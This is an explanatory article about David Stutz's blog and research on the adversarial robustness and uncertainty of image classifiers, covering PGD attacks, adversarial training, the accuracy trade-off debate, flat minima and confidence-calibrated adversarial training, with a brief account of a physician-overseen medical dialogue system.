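# David Stutz's blog davidstutz.de on adversarial robustness and uncertainty

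## The blog, its author and its readers

davidstutz.de is the personal website of David Stutz, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the reliability of deep neural networks. He uses it to explain his research field, with code that readers can run, and to advise people who are considering a doctorate.

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixels and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that these probabilities fit a large collection of labelled images. Such a network can correctly classify nearly every new photograph of the usual kind and still fail on most of them after someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Adversarial robustness, the blog's field, is the study of these failures and how to prevent them. Uncertainty estimation, a related field, is the study of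 whether a network gives any usable sign that its answer may be wrong.

In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Stutz (2022) defends three views that recur in his work. He found no inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, although earlier work had reported one. He trained networks to give manipulated inputs low confidence, so that a system can refuse to classify them. Since even a robust network has no guarantee, he also argued for predicting sets of classes that contain the right one with a probability the user chooses.

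### From web development to DeepMind

*David Stutz*, a profile on the programmers' site CodersRank, lists his early jobs. He was a web developer at a German computer firm from 2009 to 2014. From January to September 2017 he was a student researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where he worked on his master's thesis about completing 3D shapes from scattered measurement points. The profile also links to a CV on davidstutz.de whose URL is dated December 2014, so the site is probably older than his research career. He graduated from RWTH Aachen University and moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken in October 2017.

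Stutz's doctorate began with the same 3D shapes, now for autonomous driving, and then turned to robustness. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *David Stutz* lists sixteen publications from 2018 to 2024, including his thesis, and fourteen of them concern robustness in some form. Some of this work deals with damaged weights instead of manipulated inputs. Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but flips bits in the memory that holds the network, and Stutz trained networks to tolerate those errors.

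Bernt Schiele supervised the thesis, with Matthias Hein as second supervisor. In his acknowledgements, Stutz recalls many heated debates with Hein about experimental setup and evaluation. Such debates matter more in adversarial robustness than in most of machine learning, because a defence can look strong only because nobody has tested it with a good attack. Stutz defended the thesis on 22 July 2022. He had already interned at DeepMind, and he thanks a colleague there for the opportunity to return full-time.

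Some of his later work is in medicine. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical dialogue, that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient for a physician, who edits the drafts and decides what to send. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) gives the full account; Stutz is one of its 35 authors and submitted the paper. The team tested the system on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Overseeing physicians and independent raters preferred its diagnoses and plans to those of clinicians who worked under the same restriction.

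Stutz and Harris warn against concluding from this that the system is better than clinicians. The clinicians had no training in the workflow, physicians are not used to withholding advice, and each case received a single rating. The system's wordy notes also lengthened the physicians' review.

The design resembles the second view in the thesis, that a network should sometimes decline to answer, but the mechanism is different. AMIE's restriction applies to every patient, however confident the system is, whereas a classifier with a reject option abstains only when its confidence falls below a threshold. Google Research's page on Alan Karthikesalingam, one of Stutz's co-authors, also lists Stutz as a co-author of a feasibility study of conversational diagnostic AI in primary care.

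### What the site holds

The blog's technical articles include a series on adversarial examples and adversarial training. Stutz published code for the series in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. The series covers topics from basic attacks to confidence-calibrated adversarial training, his own method for training a network to make low-confidence predictions on manipulated inputs.

He released much more code for the research behind that method. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) comes with a repository and a project page. The repository holds trained networks for three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). It also holds the training procedures and a range of attacks, all with a common interface, so a reader can download a network and attack it within a few dozen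 lines of Python. This is valuable because a claim of robustness depends on which attack the network withstood, including the attack's step size and number of restarts, and a reader with the code can change both.

The blog also offers career advice. In 2018, half a year into his doctorate, Stutz wrote an article about choosing a PhD program. As he explains in *What I Learned About PhD Programs*, he republished it four years later, keeping most of the original text and adding passages headed "Updated opinion", so readers can compare much of what he believed at the start of his doctorate with what he believed at the end.

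In 2018 Stutz advised candidates to look past a university's reputation to the individual research group. He checked the group's papers from the previous one to three years, especially those by doctoral students, and how soon after starting those students had published. In the update he still puts the group first but gives the institution more weight, because it determines the computing infrastructure, the administrative support and the chances to meet other researchers. He now tells candidates to ask about these directly, since most candidates do not.

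Stutz at first passed on the common advice to collaborate by building a network and visiting more than one group, adding that he would need some years to judge it. He later wrote that collaboration depends on the place. Some groups routinely write joint papers, while in others the student has to start them and keep them going, which can be difficult.

His view of advisors hardened, and he writes that whenever he met doctoral students who were struggling or had quit, a bad advisor played a key role. This evidence is limited to people he met, and it leaves out students who had a bad advisor and finished anyway. He also says he fell into the trap of treating the doctorate as a short period of hard work and cutting back on friends, hobbies and decent housing to get through it.

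One section, on whether to do a doctorate at all, is entirely new. In it, he points out that doctoral students give up salaries and promotions. He also suspects that people with doctorates earn more on average partly because of who chooses to do one.

### Who reads it

The evidence of the blog's readership is indirect. Another person's website has a full copy of the PhD article, with Stutz's name and a link to the original. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems links to his site from its alumni page *David Stutz*. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics links to the blog from a page that also offers bachelor's and master's thesis topics on adversarial robustness, where students choosing a subject can find it.

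Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-adversarial-examples-training-articles*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, records 68 stars and 5 forks for the code that goes with the blog series. On the code-hosting site GitHub, users star a repository to bookmark it and fork it to make a copy they can change. These counts measure interest in the code but don't show how many people read the blog, because people can star a repository without opening the articles and read the articles without a GitHub account. Citations of Stutz's papers are an even less direct measure of readership, because they count researchers who used a result, wherever they found it. The blog's subjects suggest two audiences that may overlap very little, people learning to program attacks and defences and people deciding about a doctorate.

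### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. The word "slightly" needs a number, and this is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, gives the attacker's problem as

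$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad l_b \le x+\delta \le l_u .$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the weights of the network and δ the change to the image. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within the budget and keeping every pixel between the lowest and highest permitted values, l_b and l_u.

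The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

Robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another. In the code examples of Stutz and his co-authors, the budgets for handwritten digits are 0.3 under L∞ and 3 under L2, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An attacker who turns nine of them from black to white makes a change of L2 length √9 = 3, which is within the L2 budget but exceeds the L∞ budget because each of those pixels changes by 1. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the L∞ budget, but the L2 length of that change is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, almost three times the L2 budget.

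(Anyone who copies the repository's example for comparing the four norms should correct it first. The loop passes the L∞ attack to the test function every time, so it prints results for one attack under four labels.)

The usual way to search for the worst change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. In its basic form under the L∞ norm the attack starts from a random change within the budget and then repeats one update:

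$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta))\big).$$

Each pixel moves by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then brings the result back inside the limits. The repository's example sets α to 0.05 and ε to 0.3. If a grey pixel of value 0.5 has already moved up by 0.28, another upward step would take the change to 0.33, so the projection cuts it to 0.30 and the pixel ends at 0.80. A pixel that started at 0.9 can rise only by 0.1, because it may not exceed 1. The example runs 40 steps with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and backtracking, which undoes steps that don't help.

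PGD is a local search. If it finds an adversarial example, the network has failed on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack or another random start might still succeed. The standard measure of success is robust test error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong either as they are or after an attack within the budget. If a network misclassifies 5 of 100 untouched images and an attack flips 40 of the other 95, the robust test error is 45%. The true worst-case error is at least that high, so a low robust test error is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong.

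### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into a teacher. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a saddle-point problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network has to do well on the worst version of each image rather than on the original. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. For each small batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack on the next batch starts afresh against the new weights. This is slower than ordinary training because a 40-step attack needs 40 gradient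 computations before each weight update.

On handwritten digits, the best network in the 2017 paper kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks tested. The paper also found that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify untouched images, because the boundary between classes can be far more complicated. Ordinary networks make almost no mistakes on untouched digits, so a gap remains. With his first robustness papers, Stutz entered the dispute over whether some such gap is unavoidable and whether robust training must also reduce accuracy on untouched images.

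### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly. Its confidence in a single prediction is the probability it gives to the class it has chosen. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, reports 99% confidence on each, and gets ten wrong. If it were well calibrated, it would get about one wrong. Its 90% accuracy may be acceptable, but it is overconfident by nine percentage points, and a user who relies on the stated confidence will expect a tenth of the errors that occur. Rejecting every prediction below 95% confidence would not help, since all ten mistakes were made with 99% confidence.

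Better calibration alone would not make the 95% rule work. If the same classifier assigned 90% confidence to every image, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but no threshold could separate the ten mistakes from the ninety correct answers. Rejection works only if confidence is lower where the network is wrong. Suppose instead that the classifier assigns 98% to fifty images and gets 49 right, and assigns 82% to the other fifty and gets 41 right. Accuracy is still 90% and calibration is still perfect, but the 95% rule now keeps fifty images with only one mistake among them. The user has to handle the other fifty some other way.

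Calibration also holds only for the kind of input it was measured on. An attacker allowed large enough perturbations could turn all 100 images into adversarial examples and reduce accuracy to zero while the stated confidence stays at 98 or 99%. Stutz's thesis describes this tendency of deep networks to assign high confidence to their predictions on perturbed inputs and on inputs unrelated to the task.

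## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images, and researchers disagree about why. Stutz thinks the network has a harder task and too few examples to learn it from, so a network can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the conflict can come from the data itself, in which case more training examples would not remove it.

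### The case for an unavoidable cost

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification task in which they could prove that robustness conflicts with accuracy. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of features, which are the classifier's numerical inputs. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are almost useless individually. Each follows a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1, where μ is small.

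With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. This change is too small to flip the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

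The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If a classifier's error rate on untouched examples is at most e, then against an attacker with an L∞ budget of at least 2μ,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. More training data does not raise these limits, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

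The experiments on real images showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 of its range (about 3%), adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.93% and lowered accuracy on untouched images from 92.20% to 79.57%. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on untouched images, especially for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This is hard to reconcile with Stutz's view, which predicts that more data should close the gap.

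### Whose label counts

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in this task changes the right answer. They count a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the data distribution. Their illustration has a reliable feature, which matches the label y 90% of the time, and another feature with mean 3y. If an example has label +1 but its reliable feature is −1, the attacker moves the other feature from 3 to −3. Both features then indicate −1, so −1 is the best possible answer. It is also the best answer when the reliable feature is +1, because the other feature's −3 outweighs it. They concede that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

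The objection works for the invented task, where only the distribution determines the label. It is less convincing for photographs, because people decide what a photograph shows. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change, even if the new pixel pattern is more common in photographs of dogs. If natural images contain many such weak but predictive patterns, a network that uses them will gain accuracy and lose robustness, much as in the theorem.

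*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Its reason is that images from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in benchmark test sets, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those sets. Training may still fail to find such a classifier, though. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this too, writing that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may be accurate because they rely on fragile features.

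### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Stutz's positive argument starts from the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on which he assumes realistic images lie. Pictures of a handwritten 5 have 784 pixels each but differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and thickness. If ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, classifying them correctly is an additional task that makes learning harder but doesn't contradict the original task of classifying realistic images.

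To test this, Stutz and colleagues needed a dataset with a known manifold, so they made FONTS. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and its manifold is everything the drawing program can produce. They also used handwritten digits (EMNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA). For these they approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a generative model in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code z and a decoder turns a code back into an image. A third network learns to tell the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that changing the code should not change the class.

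An ordinary attack changes pixels. Their on-manifold attack changes the code instead:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

Here f is the classifier, dec is the decoder, ζ is the change to the code, and η is the largest change allowed to any number in the code. The paper sets η to 0.3. The search follows gradients as before, but it only tries images that the decoder can produce. The paper uses these tools to support four claims.

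**Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.** The team measured how far 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on the digits lay from the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the perturbation pointed straight away from the manifold. The result was similar on the digits, where the team approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours. These measurements don't show that leaving the manifold is what fools the network, because random noise would also leave it almost at right angles. In a space of 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace.

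**Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.** Attacks on 2,500 test images found them, though they were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes typically removed details such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

**Robustness on the manifold is a form of ordinary accuracy.** The team trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and the digits but weaker on clothing, where the VAE-GAN's images were less like the classifier's actual mistakes. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy, most of all on FONTS with few training images. The benefit nearly vanished on clothing but returned when the team replaced the VAE-GAN with rotations, shifts and similar transformations chosen to fool the network.

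**Better accuracy does not reduce ordinary robustness.** As more training data lowered the test error of normally trained networks, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. However, these networks had little robustness to lose. The attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against simple fully connected networks at every level of accuracy, so the success rate could hardly have risen.

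The result for adversarially trained networks on FONTS is better evidence. With 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, they matched the accuracy of normally trained ones, as one would expect if robustness requires more data rather than lower accuracy. However, half of the images in the adversarial training were unperturbed, which may make the result look better than it is. When Tsipras and colleagues tried the same mixture on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

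### Natural images

The manifold study's most natural images are faces, which the team shrank to 56 × 48 pixels and sorted into only two classes, male and female. The VAE-GAN had trouble even with these images, and most of the on-manifold adversarial examples did not look realistic. The study therefore gives little reason to expect its results about the manifold to hold for varied photographs.

There is much more evidence on the loss of accuracy itself. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares nearly all of 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on untouched images. The loss was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.52 points on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the budget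 is half as big. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one, but the loss on CIFAR-10 is almost the same, 7.92 points, when only identical architectures are compared.

These figures measure how much accuracy has been lost to robustness with the methods used so far, and the unavoidable loss may be smaller. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 fits Stutz's explanation, since that dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. It would also fit the explanation of Tsipras and colleagues if telling more classes apart requires more of the fragile features.

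### Robust overfitting and flat minima

Adversarial training also makes poor use of its data. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training images. Shortly after epoch 60, when they first reduced the size of the weight updates, the network began to show robust overfitting, meaning that robust loss rose on test images while it kept falling on training images. Robust loss on test images reached about 4, although giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would result in a loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The network did worse because it was often confidently wrong. Its final robust error was 62.8% on test images and 10.7% on training images. Stopping training early would have given 54.6% on test images.

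Flatness is a possible explanation. The weights that are best for the training images are not exactly the best for the test images. This mismatch does little harm if training has found a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change, but it can do a lot of harm at a sharp minimum.

To measure flatness, let R(w) be the robust loss of a network with weights w, that is, its loss after the worst change to the image within the budget. The two measures are then

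$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[R(w+\nu)\big] - R(w), \qquad \text{worst-case} = \max_{\nu} R(w+\nu) - R(w),$$

averaged over test images. Lower values mean a flatter minimum. The change ν to the weights may be at most a fraction ξ of the size of each layer's weights:

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\, \|w^{(l)}\|_2 \quad \text{for every layer } l .$$

The team set ξ to 0.5 for random changes and to 0.00075 for the worst case, where even tiny changes do great damage. They computed new adversarial examples for each changed network.

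The limit is relative because rescaling a network's weights can leave its predictions unchanged. A common measure of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, was 1,990 for the plain adversarially trained network. Rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

The study compared many variants of adversarial training. These six show the range:

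| Training method | Robust test error | With early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (varied image distortions) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AT-AWP (also trains against weight changes) | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that favours flat minima) | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
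| SiLU (a different activation function) | 60.0% | 53.7% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Flatness matched robust error less closely. Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum on average but ranked tenth of the 19 listed methods by robust test error.

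The abstract of Stutz's thesis presents sharp minima as a cause of robust overfitting, while the 2021 paper at one point describes robust overfitting as causing sharper minima. Sharpness and robust test loss rise together during training, so the correlations are compatible with either direction of causation.

Experiments with methods designed to find flat minima are better evidence for the thesis's version, and two such methods, AT-AWP and Entropy-SGD, did reduce robust test error. But the network also fit its training images less closely, with robust training error of 43.1% under AT-AWP and 46.1% under Entropy-SGD, compared with 10.7% under plain adversarial training. Weaker fitting could produce both the flatter minimum and the better test result. AutoAugment, which changes only the images, had a similar effect.

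The results with early stopping support the same conclusion. At the end of training, the most robust group of methods had an average robust test error of 54.3% and the least robust group 61.0%. With early stopping, the averages were 53.6% and 54.4%. Most of the difference at the end of training therefore came from how much each group had overfitted. To show that sharpness is the cause, an experiment would have to vary flatness while keeping the fit to the training images constant.

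### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, seem at first to contradict Stutz. They found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confident and wrong. Their measure of sharpness for a single input is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_j \hat y_j (1-\hat y_j) \cdot \sum_i \phi_i^2 ,$$

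where w stands for the weights of the final layer only, ŷ_j for the probability of class j and φ_i for the numbers that enter that layer. The middle factor depends only on the predicted probabilities. With two classes at 50% each it is 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. Confidence therefore makes the loss look flat whether or not the prediction is right. Walter and colleagues followed a ten-step attack on a normally trained ResNet-18 and saw sharpness peak as the image crossed the boundary between two classes, then fall almost to zero on the wrong side.

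Stutz and colleagues measured a different kind of flatness. They changed the weights in every layer and recorded the robust loss over many images, mostly for adversarially trained networks. Walter and colleagues calculated the curvature of the ordinary loss in one layer, one input at a time, for networks without adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that flatness of the ordinary loss does not necessarily accompany robustness, so the two findings are compatible. Walter and colleagues describe the 2021 study as one of flat regions in input space, although it measured flatness with respect to the weights. Their own result does rule out treating flatness around an input as a sign that the network has classified it correctly.

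They also derived a formula for how far an input can move before its loss rises by more than a chosen amount. Opazo (2026) disproved the formula with a counterexample in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. By the formula, changes of up to 0.0299 should raise the loss by at most 0.0001, but in the counterexample a change of 0.01 raises it by 0.0023. The error comes from assuming that once training has minimised the average loss, the loss has no slope at any training example. The slopes of individual examples can cancel out without being zero. The observation about confident mistakes doesn't depend on this formula.

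### Errors in the stored weights

A network on a low-voltage chip also needs to tolerate changed weights. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) trained networks with random bit flips, limited the size of the weights and stored them in a more error-tolerant number format. On CIFAR-10, this allowed energy savings of 20% with an accuracy loss of at most 1%, or 30% with a loss of 2.5%. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) extends the method to bit flips chosen by an attacker. Limiting the size of the weights also helps against changed images. In the flatness study, it reduced robust test error from 62.8% to 56.5%.

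### What more data has achieved

The highest robust accuracy Bunzel lists on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, from a network that is 93.6% accurate on unmodified images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, gives the record as 74%, for a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. Either way, robust test error is still about 25%.

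Much of the progress since 2021 has come from artificial training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training photographs. The images come from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training on such images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

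This supports Stutz's claim that robust learning needs more examples, though the examples need not be new photographs. In the standard method, the diffusion model learns from the same photographs as the classifier, so it generates more samples from an approximation of the data manifold, much as Stutz's VAE-GANs did. He and his co-authors had expected training on the manifold to become more useful as generative models improved. However, today's method still perturbs the pixels of the generated images rather than their latent codes.

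However, his estimate of 1.5 to 2 times as much data for FONTS does not hold for photographs. Even the record network's 93.6% is below the roughly 96% that Bunzel gives for ordinary networks of a similar type, and further gains require much more data and computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a finding by Prach and Lampert that, for provably robust networks on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about five points of robust accuracy. It also cites a projection by Bartoldson and colleagues that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used. An extrapolation that long cannot show whether the remaining loss of accuracy is inherent, but it suggests that more data alone will not remove it with current methods.

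## Training a network to reject adversarial examples

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack. Stutz's second proposal lets a network reject an image when its confidence is below a threshold, so that a person or a backup system can handle it. Ordinary adversarial training makes such a threshold less useful because it rewards high confidence on every manipulated image within the budget.

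His alternative is confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele describe in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019). The network's confidence should fall as a manipulated image moves further from the original. It can misclassify a heavily perturbed image as long as its confidence is low.

### How the training works

The program trains on half of each batch in the ordinary way, with untouched images and their true labels. For each image x in the other half, it first searches for the change δ that gives some wrong class k the highest possible probability f_k:

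$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y}\; f_k(x+\delta).$$

The usual attack maximises the loss on the true label y, which does not always produce high confidence in a wrong label. Suppose one perturbed image gets 1% for the true label and 11% for each of nine wrong ones, while another gets 40% for the true label and 60% for a single wrong one. The usual attack selects the first image because its loss is higher, at 4.6 against 0.9. But a classifier that rejects predictions with less than 50% confidence would reject the first image, and would accept and misclassify the second.

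The program then computes a target ỹ, the probabilities that the network should give for the perturbed image:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\, u, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\, \|\delta\|_\infty/\epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Here e_y puts all the probability on the true label, and u spreads it evenly over all classes. The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target moves from e_y to u. The paper uses ρ = 10, although the short MNIST example in the public code uses 12.

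Take ten classes, a budget of 0.3 and a change of 0.03. Then λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so the true label gets 0.349 + 0.651/10 ≈ 41.4% and each wrong label gets 6.5%. The same calculation for other sizes shows how steeply the target falls:

| Size of the change, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the true label | Target for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.904 | 91.4% | 1.0% |
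| 10% | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The loss on the perturbed image is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's prediction:

$$-\sum_k \tilde y_k \log f_k(x+\delta).$$

When the target is uniform, this loss is smallest if the network gives every class a probability of 10%. A confident prediction raises the loss even if the prediction is right.

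Stutz and his co-authors expected this training to help against attacks not used in training. Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident up to the edge of the budget, but the network can't sensibly stay confident beyond that edge, where images of another class may begin. Low confidence is easier to extend because it is reasonable almost anywhere far from the training images.

After training, they set the threshold using held-out images, without adversarial examples, so that the network keeps at least 99% of the images it classifies correctly. If the network correctly classifies 980 of 1,000 held-out images, it may reject at most nine of those 980.

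### Counting errors when a classifier may abstain

Ordinary robust test error is misleading for such a network because it counts every wrong label, however low the network's confidence. Once the target is uniform, CCAT no longer trains the network to rank the true label highest. The paper reports an ordinary robust test error of 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, which would be far too high if the network had to label every input.

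The paper therefore counts only inputs that the classifier accepts. With c for confidence, τ for the threshold and ŷ for the predicted class, the thresholded robust test error is

$$\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta) \ge \tau} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_n+\delta) \ne y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[c(x_n+\delta) \ge \tau]} .$$

The numerator is the number of images for which the network accepts and misclassifies at least one version, original or perturbed. The denominator is the number of images for which it accepts at least one version. In practice, both depend on which perturbed versions the attacks find.

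Suppose a network accepts 98 of 100 unperturbed images, and misclassifies four of those 98 as well as the two it rejects. An attack then changes the predicted class on 90 of the 94 correctly classified images, but only 30 of these wrong predictions have high enough confidence to be accepted. The network also rejects every perturbed version of the two images it originally rejected. The ordinary robust test error is (4 + 2 + 90)/100, or 96%, while the thresholded error is (4 + 30)/98, or about 35%.

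The threshold doesn't always make such a large difference. On CIFAR-10, against the kind of attack used in training, CCAT's thresholded error was still 68.4%. For untouched CIFAR-10 images, the paper gives CCAT's error after rejection as 6.7% in one place and 8.7% in another. Normal training has an error of 7.4%, so it's unclear which method is more accurate on these images.

### Testing a defence that uses confidence

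Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific defence. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Against CCAT, such an attack has to look for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, because the threshold rejects low-confidence predictions.

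Stutz, Hein and Schiele built such attacks themselves, and Stutz and colleagues released code that lets readers repeat them. A network that gives every class a probability of about 10% over a whole region has little gradient there, so an attack can stall even though a confident error exists nearby. Momentum, backtracking and restarts reduce this risk. The attacks on confidence can also start from the original image, where the network is usually confident.

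When an attack makes several attempts on each image, the evaluation can keep the one that is worst for the network. Suppose two attempts each fool the network on 30 of 100 images, with no image in common. Their average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60% of the images.

The code covers all four norms and includes attacks that use only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Other attacks change only a frame around the image. Another test starts from random noise and raises the probability of any class. Noise has no correct label, so every such image that the network accepts is an error.

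The repository's short evaluation example is weaker than the paper's tests. It loads a CCAT network and attacks it on only 100 images by maximising the ordinary loss. A serious test would instead use the CCAT training example's objective, which targets confidence in a wrong class.

### Results against known and larger attacks

With these attacks, Stutz and his co-authors found that CCAT networks trained only on L∞ adversarial examples also resisted larger changes, and changes measured in other norms, better than adversarially trained networks did. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues tested CCAT again with stronger attacks. They ran a separate search for each wrong class, with 200 steps, several starting points and three step sizes. They also used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and kept the worst result for each of 1,000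 test images.

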